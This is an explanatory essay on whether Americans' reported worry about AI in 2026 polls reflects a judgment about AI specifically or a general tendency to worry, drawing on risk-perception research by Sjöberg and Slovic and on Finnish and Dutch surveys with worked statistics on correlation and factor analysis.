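# Is public worry about AI a distinct judgment or general technology anxiety?

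## What surveys of AI worry measure

AI worry is the level of worry or concern a person reports when a survey asks about artificial intelligence (AI) or one of its effects, such as job losses. Americans report a great deal of it in polls. It is harder to establish what their answers measure, because people who worry about one hazard tend to worry about others too. Answers to a poll about AI may therefore reflect some of that general tendency as well as opinions of AI. Psychologists faced the same problem with older hazards such as nuclear power, and they developed many of the tools for dealing with it.

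### The polls of 2026

Pew Research Center has asked US adults a version of one question about AI every year since 2021. In June 2026, for *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), it asked 3,488 adults from a standing panel of randomly recruited people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned, with a margin of sampling error of 1.8 points. Pew swaps the order of the first two options between respondents, so that neither gains from coming first, and always puts the mixed option last. In 2021, when the wording was slightly different, 37% were more concerned than excited.

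Other polls have asked about the pace of AI development and whether AI is good or bad. In late September, the polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought the pace too fast, 8% thought it too slow and about a quarter were content with it. Two weeks later, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 adults, with a margin of error of 2 points. In that poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, but respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

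Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked the starkest question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), from the end of September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples, run by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Ipsos for ABC and the Post. More people are negative than positive about AI in all five, but the positive share varies widely with how the question is asked. Only 9% were positive in each of the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle answer that many people chose, while 42% told Ipsos that AI is good for society.

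That is good evidence that the results are not a quirk of wording. It is much weaker evidence that the polls measure opinions of AI in particular, because all five comparisons rest on questions about AI. A person who takes a gloomy view of most things would give gloomy answers to all of them.

### One answer, several sources

The 52% of people Pew counts as "more concerned than excited" about AI could have different reasons for choosing that answer. One might be a translator who has seen clients switch to machine translation and expects AI to end the profession. Another might worry about AI, but also about crime, tap water and bus brakes. A third might dislike new technology in general and have felt much the same about genetically modified food.

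Only the translator's answer is a distinct judgment, meaning a worry that depends on the person's beliefs about AI in particular and that nobody could predict from their worry about other things. The translator might still be wrong about the trade. A worry can be distinct without being informed. An informed worry rests on relevant facts or reasons and changes when they change.

Pollsters could better distinguish judgments about AI from general technology anxiety by asking about beliefs directly, and they often do. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues separate what people think about a thing from what they feel about it and how they act. They drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI and found that the vast majority of those in public opinion surveys concern what people think. They also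 criticize researchers for making too little use of validated measures, which are sets of questions already tested for whether they measure what they are supposed to.

Pew's June survey asked about both feelings and beliefs. Its concerned-or-excited question is about a feeling. Its question about what AI would do to the number of jobs in the US over the next 20 years is about a belief, and 71% expected fewer jobs. *What worries people about AI* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, includes a question that is more directly about feeling, from a September 2025 survey of 1,519 US adults. Half agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI", 29% were neutral and 22% disagreed. In the same sample, 82% were at least somewhat concerned about AI taking jobs. Evidently many people will say they are concerned about an effect of AI without saying that AI makes them anxious.

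Asking people how concerned they are about a risk doesn't measure how likely they think it is. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and somebody can answer "somewhat concerned" while thinking this very improbable, or with no view of its probability. Roser reads the resulting 73% as a majority who believe there is such a risk. When the ABC poll had people rate the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, 33% called it high. The two figures don't contradict each other, since "somewhat concerned" is a much lower bar than "high risk", but the 33% is the better starting point for finding out what the public believes about extinction.

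Some survey questions don't separate worry about AI from worry about other technology. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers told Gallup they worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup asked about technology in general. AI was in the news all year and may well account for the whole rise, but a cashier thinking of self-checkout machines would give the same answer as a programmer thinking of chatbots.

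Careful wording helps with some of these problems, but it cannot distinguish the translator from the person who worries about most things, since both may sincerely believe that AI will destroy jobs. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the same people about other topics and see how their answers correlate.

### Correlation, shared variance and the general factor

If 50 people out of 100 worry about AI and 50 worry about crime, they could be the same 50 people or two groups with nobody in common. The published percentages would be identical either way.

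A correlation captures the difference. A researcher takes each person's distance above or below the average on each of the two questions, multiplies the two distances, and averages the products across everyone. Dividing that average by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers) of each question puts the result on a scale from −1 to +1. In the example, complete overlap gives +1 and no overlap gives −1. If 25 people worry about both, which is the number expected by chance, the correlation is 0.

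Now suppose 35 people worry about both. Then 70% of those who worry about AI also worry about crime, compared with 30% of everybody else, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4. Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in answers to one question that answers to the other can account for. Here it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%. A straight-line prediction from worry about crime leaves the other 84% of the variation in AI worry unexplained. Correlations between survey answers often suggest a stronger connection than the shared variance does.

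A survey that asks about ten hazards instead of two has 45 pairs of questions, each with its own correlation. If all the correlations are positive, so that people who score high on one hazard tend to score high on the rest, a single statistical dimension called a general factor can often summarize most of the pattern. Each person has a position on the factor, and each question has a loading, which is the correlation between people's answers to that question and their positions on the factor. The square of the loading is the share of variance in the answers that the factor accounts for. If AI worry had a loading of 0.6, the general factor would account for 36% of the variance in AI worry, and the other 64% would be specific variance.

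Specific variance is an upper limit on how much of AI worry could be a distinct judgment, because it includes random error: misread questions, slips of the finger, answers that people made up on the spot. Say that repeated testing showed 20% of the variance in the AI question to be noise of this sort. Then 44% would be left for stable views that belong to AI and don't show up in the general factor. (These figures are made up to show the arithmetic.)

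A general factor summarizes correlations but doesn't explain them. A tendency to rate all risks high or low, which the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg called general risk sensitivity, would produce one. So would a response style, such as picking high numbers whatever the question, or real circumstances, such as poverty, that give some people more to fear from nearly everything.

### Why some hazards, and why some people

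The best-known research on risk perception addresses a different question, so its findings are easy to misapply here. In the 1970s, psychologists at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, studied why the public fears some technologies far more than their death tolls would suggest. Car crashes kill many more people every year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) had people rate technologies and activities on characteristics such as how many people an accident would affect and how soon the harm would appear. The group later had experts, students and members of two civic clubs rate thirty activities and technologies on nine such characteristics, and the average ratings of the four groups were much alike. Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) brought this approach, known as the psychometric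 paradigm, to a wide scientific readership. Its central result is that how much dread a hazard inspires and how unfamiliar it is explain much of its place in the public's ranking.

AI seems to score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, which may help explain why people rate it as riskier than, say, bicycles. It doesn't follow that these qualities explain why one person rates AI as riskier than their neighbour does. An invented example shows how separate the differences between hazards can be from the differences between people. Three people each rate three hazards from 0 (no risk) to 10.

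| | Cycling | Pesticides | AI | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Hazard's average | 2 | 4 | 6 | |

Everyone in this table ranks the hazards in the same order, with AI rated highest. Researchers in the psychometric paradigm use the bottom row to study why AI gets a 6 and cycling a 2. Finding out what an AI poll measures requires comparing people within the AI column, to explain why Carla gives an 8 and Ana a 5. Here the difference has nothing to do with AI, because Carla rates every hazard three points higher than Ana does. Across the three people, the correlation between worry about cycling and worry about AI is 1.

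If Ben learns something alarming about AI and raises his rating from 5 to 8, while every other rating stays the same, he and Carla now give the same answer to the AI question, and a poll would put them in the same category. The correlation between the cycling and AI ratings falls to 0.5 and the shared variance to 25%. Only the other two columns make it possible to tell that Ben's worry is a distinct judgment while Carla's still isn't.

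Real data support this warning. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the “Psychometric Paradigm”*, gave an Oregon-type questionnaire to 131 residents of Norwich, England, and analysed the answers both as averages and person by person. People differed in how risky they found the same hazard and in how they rated its characteristics. Some of the strong correlations between characteristics in the averages disappeared in the individual analysis. Langford, Marris and colleagues (1999), in *Simultaneous Analysis of Individual and Aggregate Responses in Psychometric Data*, again cautioned that comparing average scores between hazards can conceal variation.

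Averaging creates a problem separate from the choice between comparing hazards and comparing people. Most researchers who stopped averaging had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, so nobody could tell which change had weakened their results. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated the two effects with a survey in Santiago, Chile. Qualities such as dread and unfamiliarity explained less when the researchers used individual answers instead of averages, and also when they tried to explain differences among people instead of among hazards. The two reductions were about the same size.

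They explained less, but in Norwich the link between a hazard's characteristics and its perceived risk still held at the individual level for most of the characteristics. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) goes further and argues that the classic model may also account for differences among participants when the analysis includes their social and demographic circumstances. This is plausible, since someone who finds AI unusually dreadful will presumably rate it as unusually risky. But the result leaves open whether that person finds AI in particular dreadful or, like Carla, finds most things dreadful.

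Correlations between people cannot show whether the overall level of worry is specific to AI. If some piece of news added two points to everyone's rating of AI in the original table, the average would rise from 6 to 8, a large change that is entirely about AI. The correlation with cycling would stay at exactly 1, because a correlation depends only on how people differ from the average. So even if temperament accounted for every difference between the people in Pew's sample, the rise from 37% to 52% could still be a response to AI.

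## Three readings of public worry about AI

People can interpret the same polls, and the same correlations between worries, in three ways. On a dispositional reading, Pew's 52% consists largely of people who would worry about most things a pollster asked about. On a judgment reading, those people have looked at AI in particular and dislike what they see. On a mixed reading, temperament and opinion both contribute, and feeling is part of how people judge.

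### Worry as disposition

The evidence for the dispositional reading is older than the AI polls. Much of it comes from Sjöberg's research on why Swedes differed in how risky they thought nuclear waste was, in a country where plans to bury the waste had set off years of local conflict. In a magazine article, *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (1996), Sjöberg estimated that the psychometric paradigm explained only about 20% of the variance between individuals, and that cultural theory, which traces people's fears to their worldviews, explained about 5%.

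Sjöberg's alternative had three parts: a person's attitude to nuclear power, their specific fear of radiation, and their general sensitivity to risk, which matters most here. He measured general risk sensitivity by averaging each person's ratings of several hazards unconnected with radiation. "Some people are worried about virtually all risks, others about almost none," he wrote. He measured specific fear of radiation by asking about natural background radiation. Since this comes from rocks and space, a high rating for it is unlikely to be a complaint about the nuclear industry.

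These three factors together explained well over 60% of the variance in perceived nuclear waste risk in a representative Swedish sample (Sjöberg, 1996, *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*). Sjöberg (2004), in *Explaining Individual Risk Perception*, surveyed 2,523 people in municipalities that were arguing over a waste site and explained about 65% of the variance, with the expected severity of an accident as an additional predictor. Risk sensitivity, the tendency to amplify or play down all risks, was again among the main factors. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (2009), in *Public risk perception of nuclear waste*, also explained about 65% with a model that included risk sensitivity.

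Those percentages are for the predictors combined, and two of the original three predictors are about nuclear power and radiation, so the percentages don't show that disposition alone accounts for most of the worry. A smaller American study gives a better idea of how well general sensitivity can predict risk ratings. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), Sjöberg had 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California, rate 51 technological and environmental risks from 0 to 100. He then used the average of each person's other 50 ratings, as a measure of sensitivity, to predict each rating.

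Trust in the officials who handle society's problems explained 2.6% of the variance in risk ratings on average. When Sjöberg added risk sensitivity, a similar average for 36 social problems, and a measure of general dissatisfaction with life, this rose to 47.9%. Worldview scales added less than one percentage point. Dissatisfaction correlated only weakly with the risk ratings, so the two averages must account for most of the increase.

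If AI resembles the typical hazard on that list, people's answers about other hazards predict close to half of the variation in their worry about AI. Some of the rest is random error, so stable opinions of AI could explain quite a small share. In a Swedish-language book chapter, *Riskperception och attityder* (2016), Sjöberg suggested that the tendency to judge risks as large or small may be a personality trait.

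Critics of the nuclear waste model objected that a person's attitude to nuclear power, fear of radiation and rating of nuclear waste are almost the same thing, so they naturally correlate. Sjöberg called the objection misleading and false. Even if the critics are right, their objection doesn't apply to general risk sensitivity, because he built that score from hazards unrelated to radiation.

The dispositional reading also applies to people who aren't worried. In Sjöberg's 2004 survey, people who denied nearly all risk from nuclear waste outnumbered extreme alarmists by two to one. If temperament explains why Carla gives AI an 8, it may also explain why somebody else gives it a 1. Anyone who uses this reading to dismiss the worried can't consistently treat the few who told Pew they were mainly excited as unbiased judges of the technology.

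This reading has limits. The Fresno sample was small, and its members were older and better educated than most Americans. Sjöberg attributed the result to "scale use or sensitivity", so some of his respondents may simply have tended to choose high numbers. General risk sensitivity is also different from being a fearful person. In *Specifying factors in radiation risk perception* (2000), Sjöberg gave people a questionnaire about their fears and found that fear was only weakly related to the risks they perceived. He also didn't think that disposition explained everything. His 1996 article ends by claiming that "risk is specific" and that each major new hazard brings new factors with it.

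### Worry as a judgment about AI

People's answers to poll questions about particular effects support reading public worry about AI as a distinct judgment. AI affects their jobs, their ability to tell what is true, and who is in control, and most of them can say what they expect to go wrong. Pew's respondents mostly expected AI to lead to job losses. Many of Verasight's were concerned about job losses without being anxious about AI, so they were apparently not using "concerned" as a polite word for "anxious". A voter who has seen a convincing fake video of a politician has a reason to worry about AI that doesn't apply to tap water or bus brakes.

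In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. This is decent evidence that worry about AI isn't simply a party position, as opinions on climate change often are in the United States. It is weaker evidence against the dispositional reading, since both parties include people who worry about everything.

More of ABC's respondents thought AI bad for society than thought it bad for them personally. This is also weaker evidence than often supposed that people are weighing up AI with some care, because Sjöberg had found long before that people rate nearly all risks as larger for others than for themselves. The gap tends to be widest for hazards that people think they can control, such as smoking. His *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) describes a 1999 Swedish survey in which people also saw the risks of computers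 and the internet mainly as a problem for others. One would expect such a gap for any technology that people feel able to handle.

Stronger evidence would show people's ratings of one hazard changing while their ratings of others stay the same. Sjöberg's comparison of Swedish nuclear waste experts with the public comes close. The experts rated the risks of nuclear waste far lower than the public did, but they gave the same ratings as the public to non-nuclear risks and even to radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses. If the experts were just calmer people, they should have rated every risk lower. Something about nuclear waste in particular made the difference, whether their knowledge, their familiarity with the work or their stake in the industry.

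Public opinion in Sweden has also changed on one nuclear question without changing on a related one. *Risk communication between experts and the public* (Sjöberg, 2007) reports that people in two municipalities became more favourable to a local nuclear waste repository while engineers were investigating the bedrock there. Both places already had nuclear power plants with a good safety record, and many residents worked in the industry. In the rest of Sweden, people became more favourable to nuclear power but no more willing to have its waste buried near them. General risk sensitivity can't explain why these attitudes changed separately.

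These findings about nuclear power show only that public worry about a technology can be specific. There is less direct evidence about AI. The sociologist Paul McClure, quoted in Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (2017), said that Americans who fear robots, AI and other technology they don't understand "are not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people", although they reported more anxiety than others.

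### Feeling as part of judging

The work of Paul Slovic, the psychologist whose 1987 review made the psychometric paradigm widely known, suggests that people's worries can be shaped by feelings and still have substance. When experts in his group's studies rated how risky a technology was, their ratings followed the number of people it killed each year. Lay people could estimate the deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk ratings also depended on other things, such as whether an accident could be catastrophic or threaten future generations. Slovic argued that the public often lacks information but has a richer idea of risk than experts do, and that expert assessments tend to omit its legitimate concerns.

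A local vote in Sweden illustrates such concerns. In 1995 the people of Storuman, a northern community of about 7,000, voted on whether the nuclear waste company could keep looking for a site there, and 70.5% said no. Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg then interviewed people on both sides. *Physical and Managed Risk of Nuclear Waste* (Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, 1997) reports that opponents spoke of tradition, personal control, future generations and keeping the wilderness intact, while supporters spoke of jobs and investment. An estimate of deaths per year would include hardly any of this, but all of it is relevant to whether a community should accept a repository.

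The same argument can be made about AI. Somebody who dreads a world in which machines write most of what people read may do so because of how much they care about other people's voices, and they aren't making a mistake about mortality statistics. On the mixed reading, temperament affects how strongly people react, and their beliefs and values affect what they react to, so Carla's 8 can reflect both a general tendency to worry and a real objection to AI. Slovic and his colleagues later developed an account of how people use quick good or bad feelings to judge risks, called the affect heuristic.

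Sjöberg disagreed with much of this. He pointed out that the original finding about experts came from a very small group of professional risk assessors, who couldn't have been experts on all the technologies they rated. When he studied people who worked on nuclear waste, their judgments had a similar structure to the public's and differed mainly in how high they rated the risk. This weakens Slovic's contrast between experts and lay people, but it doesn't obviously weaken his defence of the public, because if specialists also weigh more than death counts, doing so isn't a sign of ignorance.

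Sjöberg's other objection is more serious for the mixed reading. He thought people probably concluded first that nuclear power was dangerous and dreaded it as a result. He described risk perception as "a matter of intellectual judgment", however poor the inferences, and traced the public's judgments to beliefs about interfering with nature and about the limits of science. If he is right, dread can't help explain how people came to see a technology as risky. A survey that measures dread and perceived risk at the same time will find the same correlation whichever came first. To decide between the two accounts, a researcher would have to change people's feelings without changing their information, or change their information and see whether their feelings change.

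### Distinct and informed

A worry about AI can be distinct, informed, both, or neither, but people often argue about AI polls as if showing that a worry is distinct would also show that it is informed.

An illustrator who worries about very little might still worry about AI because her commissions have dried up since her clients began using image generators. Her worry is distinct, since it could not be predicted from her relaxed view of crime and pesticides. It is also informed, because she knows what has happened to her trade and would stop worrying if the commissions came back.

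Swedish opinion on nuclear waste shows how a worry can be specific to one technology without being well informed. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg asked the public, local politicians and nuclear experts how long waste stays dangerous and how deep it should be buried. The public wanted it buried deeper than the experts did. Yet the typical member of the public thought that high-level waste, mostly used nuclear fuel, stays dangerous for about 2,000 years, while the typical expert said 20,000. Among the public and the politicians, people who gave longer times were no more worried about nuclear waste in general (correlation −0.07), so their worry evidently didn't depend on how long they thought the waste stays dangerous. It may have depended on something else, and Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg suggest that many people discount anything beyond a few hundred years. An AI equivalent would be someone who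 is comfortable with every other technology but fears chatbots because of a made-up video.

A warehouse worker with no savings may worry about AI, illness, crime and the rent. Anyone who knew her other worries could guess that she worries about AI, so this worry isn't distinct. It may still be informed, because losing her job, falling ill or being robbed would hurt her more than it would hurt a colleague with savings. If she had a secure job and savings, she would worry less about AI and about most of the rest too. Her answers would add to the general factor for sensible reasons, so a general factor doesn't prove that people's worries are irrational.

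Carla rates every hazard three points higher than her neighbours do, so her worry about AI may be neither distinct nor informed. If she would give AI an 8 even if no one had ever lost a job to it, her rating mostly reflects her tendency to rate hazards highly, and we can learn very little about AI from it.

An informed worry can also turn out to be wrong. In the early 1980s many office workers feared that personal computers would take their jobs, or at least force them to learn difficult new procedures. Sjöberg (2002) considers these fears largely mistaken, because word processing proved easy to learn and made the work more pleasant, though he adds that many secretarial jobs did gradually disappear. A typist in 1981 could not have known the outcome, so we can only judge how reasonable her worry was given the evidence she had.

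Lack of worry deserves the same scrutiny. Sjöberg argued that Swedes who agreed with experts that the risk from nuclear waste was tiny or nonexistent did so because they trusted the experts, without assessing the risk themselves. People who are relaxed about AI because the companies building it seem competent are in much the same position.

### Where the readings part

The three readings differ most obviously on how much variance AI worry shares with unrelated worries. On the dispositional reading, it should share roughly as much as the Fresno risks shared with each other, and on the judgment reading, much less. The mixed reading is compatible with almost any figure, so it is hard to refute and not very informative until someone estimates how large each part is. The figure also depends on the method, so two researchers could report seemingly contradictory results from the same data. If AI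 worry shares 48% of its variance with the average of 50 other ratings, and all of the ratings correlate equally with each other, then it shares only about 24% with any single one, because averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual answers.

The readings also differ over what causes the shared part. Possible causes include temperament, response style, circumstances like the warehouse worker's, and technology orientation, meaning a person's general favour or unease toward new technology. Sjöberg's Fresno list consisted of technological and environmental risks, so a high average on it might have come from a dislike of modern industry rather than a tendency to worry about everything. Adding hazards such as burglary and slippery stairs would help distinguish the two.

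For the same reason, finding that AI worry is separate from worry about crime doesn't establish that it is a distinct judgment about AI. A person's answers about AI could be unrelated to their fear of burglary but almost identical to their answers about gene editing and drones. Their worry would then be specific to technology, but they might have no view of AI in particular.

A related question is whether people distinguish one AI threat from another. If they do, an illustrator would probably worry a good deal about AI and jobs but perhaps not at all about AI and human extinction. If most people who are very concerned about one threat are also very concerned about all the others, from fake videos to autonomous weapons, they may be reporting a general dislike of AI. That dislike would still be specific to AI, but it would give policymakers little help in deciding which threat to deal with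 first.

The most direct test of whether worry about AI is informed is whether it changes with evidence. A single poll can't show this, because someone who has just learned something alarming can give the same answer as someone who hasn't. Researchers have to ask the same people before and after an event, or give some people new information and compare them with people who didn't get it. Worry that never changed would fit the dispositional reading. But change alone wouldn't prove that people are well informed, since a frightening film can also change how worried they are.

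The last disagreement, over whether an emotional origin discredits a worry, is partly philosophical. People often notice real dangers because something makes them uneasy. But unease that a person would feel whatever AI was like carries no information about AI. Slovic took dread as a sign that people care about things that death counts leave out. Sjöberg thought it was inaccurate to call the public emotional, and that talk of "radiophobia" had mostly made conflicts over nuclear power worse.

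## Whether people who fear one hazard fear the others

The view that AI polls reflect a general disposition to worry depends on people who rate one hazard as a serious risk tending to rate unrelated hazards as serious too. Sjöberg's small Fresno survey and larger surveys in Finland and the Netherlands support this, using quite different questions. The strength of the tendency is much less certain, partly because the usual statistics make it look stronger than it is.

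### Fourteen risks in Finland

In autumn 2020, a polling company surveyed 3,050 people aged 18 to 79 in mainland Finland, as part of a series on emergencies that runs every three years. One question was "How probable do You find experiencing the following risks/threats in Your personal life?", answered on a four-point scale from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (likely). The list of 14 risks was unusually mixed. It included traffic accidents, fires, violence, health emergencies, and accidents at work and at leisure, as well as extreme weather, environmental disaster, nuclear disaster, a pandemic and war against Finland. It also included social polarization, a breakdown in the running of society, and "hybrid threats" (hostile acts short of war, such as cyberattacks and disinformation), but not AI.

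Saal and Puustinen (2023), in *Measuring Subjective Risk Perception as a Latent Construct*, tested whether a single factor could account for the answers. They first estimated the correlation for each of the 91 pairs of risks. Because four answer options record opinions only crudely, they used a method that assumes a continuous scale of opinion behind the answers and estimates the correlations between those underlying opinions. These estimates are usually higher than correlations between the recorded answers.

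One factor fitted the correlations closely, with a score of 0.038 on a common measure of misfit where 0 is perfect and researchers usually treat anything below about 0.05 as close. All 14 loadings were positive, from 0.478 for workplace accidents to 0.723 for violence. Saal and Puustinen report that the factor accounts for 43.9% of the variance, and they conclude that risk perception is a single construct rather than a set of separate perceptions.

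One factor can fit the data well and still explain only 43.9% of the variance, because fit measures how well the factor reproduces the pattern of correlations, whatever their size. If every pair of risks had correlated at 0.1, one factor would have fitted perfectly but explained very little. The squared loadings show that the factor explains 52% of the variance in answers about violence, 32% for war and 23% for workplace accidents. For nearly every risk on the list, more than half of the variance has some other source.

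Differences in people's circumstances are probably one of those other sources. The sample included people up to age 79, and a pensioner who says a workplace accident is unlikely is right, however worried they are about other hazards. Random error will account for another portion, but a survey that asks each question once can't measure how much.

The survey took place in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic, and respondents gave a pandemic the highest average rating, 3.24 out of 4. War averaged 1.71. Saal and Puustinen want the analysis repeated in calmer times, which seems wise. According to an announcement of a 2023 Finnish survey, republished by IEU Monitoring (2023), Russia's war against Ukraine clearly affected how likely Finns thought various risks were.

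Gender, age, occupation, employment, having experienced a fire or a near miss, and working in the emergency services together explained only 5.4% of the variation in people's scores on the general factor. Education and income made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that poverty or insecurity produces the general factor, at least in a country with a strong welfare state. However, unemployed people did score higher than employed people in some comparisons.

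People who had experienced a fire, or knew someone who had, scored somewhat higher across the whole list, and emergency workers scored higher still. Perhaps seeing one danger up close makes others seem more likely. People who already tended to expect trouble might also be more likely to remember a fire.

Saal's website lists the paper as an unpublished manuscript, and some of its results are inconsistent. The tables show women scoring about a quarter of a point higher than men on a scale that spans roughly five points, while the abstract says that being male predicts a higher score. People over 65 score lower than everyone else in one analysis and higher in another. These problems don't affect the loadings, but they are a reason not to rely on the findings about who worries most.

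### Worry under the flight path

The Dutch evidence is about worry itself. In 2010 the public health service for the Amsterdam area surveyed residents of five municipalities near Schiphol airport. *The Relation between Self-Reported Worry and Annoyance from Air and Road Traffic* (van den Berg, Verhagen and Uitenbroek, 2015) uses the answers of 1,968 people aged 19 to 64. The questionnaire listed 13 situations, such as living under an air route, on a busy street, below sea level, near power lines or close to a hazardous business like a fireworks factory. Respondents ticked the ones that applied to them and rated their worry about their health or safety in each from 0 to 10.

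All 78 pairs of worries correlated, 76 of them at 0.45 or higher and 38 at 0.60 or higher. Some of the overlap is unsurprising, since a petrol station is arguably a hazardous business, and worry about the airport was almost the same thing as worry about its air routes (a correlation of 0.94). But correlations weren't clearly lower for pairs with no obvious connection, such as flooding and aircraft.

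These figures probably overstate the tendency. A correlation between two worries could include only people who said they lived in both situations, and for some pairs there can't have been many. Respondents also judged for themselves whether they lived "close to" a chemical plant, and worried people may have been more likely to say they did. The Dutch word for worried, *bezorgd*, can mean either feeling worried or judging that there is a risk, and respondents may have settled on one meaning and applied it to every item.

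The same survey also shows that worry depends on the particular hazard. Respondents rated how much noise and smells from various sources annoyed them, so van den Berg and colleagues could check whether each worry was associated with the matching annoyance.

| Worry about living... | Correlation with annoyance from aircraft noise | Correlation with annoyance from city traffic noise |
|---|---|---|
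| under an air route | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| on a busy street | 0.27 | 0.49 |

Annoyance at aircraft noise accounts for 40% of the variance in worry about air routes but only 7% of the variance in worry about busy streets. If these people were just worriers and complainers, all four correlations would be about the same. The off-diagonal correlations, around 0.3, roughly indicate how strongly two complaints correlate when their subjects are largely unrelated.

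Worry was also related to a measure that did not come from the questionnaire. The proportion of people who were highly worried about living under an air route generally rose with the calculated aircraft noise level in their postcode area, apart from an unexplained dip at around 52 decibels.

Even people on busy streets who said they couldn't hear the traffic rated their worry at 2.7 out of 10 on average. Women, people over 35, people in poor health and people at high risk of anxiety or depression were all more likely to worry. Van den Berg and colleagues conclude that worry is partly a general personal trait and partly a response to the source, and that more noise affects people more if they are already inclined to worry. They didn't estimate the size of the two parts.

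Residents who faced more hazards didn't worry more about each one. The average rating was about 2.5 whether someone lived in one of the listed situations or seven. This fits the idea that people bring a personal level of worry to each hazard better than the idea that one hazard increases worry about others, so that living near a fireworks factory makes the air route overhead seem more threatening.

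### How one factor can leave most of each answer unexplained

Saal and Puustinen's "unitary construct" is compatible with the large specific variance in their own table. The arithmetic that reconciles the two findings also applies to a single factor among people's concerns about different AI threats.

Suppose a survey has k questions, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair of questions has the same correlation, r. The total variance to explain is k. If each person's answers are added up, the variance of the sums is k, from the questions themselves, plus r for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different questions. With 14 questions and a modest correlation of 0.2, the variance of the sums is 14 + 14 × 13 × 0.2 = 50.4.

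Researchers often look for the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variance, which they call the first principal component. When all the correlations are equal, the best weights are equal too. After scaling, the component's share of the total variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

which comes to 3.6 / 14, or 26%.

Reliability is a different quantity. It is the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from what the questions have in common, and it tells a researcher how consistently the scale ranks people. The shared part of each answer pushes a person's total in the same direction 14 times over, so its variance grows with the square of the number of questions: 14 × 14 × 0.2 = 39.2. The specific parts point in different directions and partly cancel. Dividing 39.2 by 50.4 gives 0.78, and the general formula is

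kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Many researchers would accept a scale with a reliability of 0.78, which could sort people into high and low worriers with reasonable confidence. But the general factor accounts for only 20% of the variance in any one answer, and the rest is specific to the question or random error.

| Questions | Average correlation | First component's share | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 36% | 0.56 |
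| 14 | 0.2 | 26% | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 22% | 0.93 |
| 14 | 0.4 | 44% | 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.6 | 63% | 0.95 |

In the first three rows, the answers are equally correlated and only the number of questions changes. Reliability rises from poor to excellent as questions are added, so a high reliability may reflect the number of questions more than how much any two worries have in common. The first component's share falls towards 20%, the figure for a single answer. The share starts too high because the component includes variance specific to each question, which has a large effect when the list is short.

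The fourth row nearly reproduces the Finnish results. A first component of 43.9% implies an average correlation of about 0.40, from which the formula predicts a reliability of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that Saal and Puustinen report. The general factor therefore accounts for about 40% of the variance in a typical rating. A Finn's other 13 ratings would predict about 36% of the variance in the fourteenth, and a single other rating would predict 16%.

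The last row uses 0.6 as the typical correlation among the Schiphol worries, which is about the middle of the range. For Fresno, Sjöberg explained 47.9% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of at most about 0.5, since his predictors included ratings of social problems as well as of other risks. The three estimates of the typical correlation are therefore 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the choice of hazards affects each of them. The Finnish list was the most varied and gave the lowest estimate, even though the method used tends to raise correlations. The other two lists covered narrower ranges of hazards.

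Estimates like these are scarce despite half a century of research on risk perception, partly because the early psychometric studies averaged out the differences between people, as Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) note in *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*. The number of factors also varies, and studies of other hazards and other people have found as many as ten.

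A single score can hide which hazards people worry about, even when it is reliable. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, combines answers from its worldwide survey into a Worry Index. The foundation's *34% of people worldwide worry about serious harm from severe weather* reports that the top worry is violent crime in Sweden, unsafe food in Singapore and severe weather in Uzbekistan. Two countries with the same index could therefore need quite different policies.

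### High numbers out of habit

Answers to unrelated questions may correlate partly because of response style. Some people tend to pick high numbers, some agree with any statement they are given, and some avoid the ends of a scale.

Response styles can make unrelated opinions look like a reliable scale. Suppose people's real opinions of 14 hazards were completely unrelated, but a habit of choosing high or low numbers accounted for 20% of the variance in every answer. Any two answers would then correlate at 0.2, the first component would explain 26% of the variance, and the scale would have a reliability of 0.78, as in the example above. A researcher could name the scale "general risk sensitivity" even though it measured only the habit of choosing high or low numbers.

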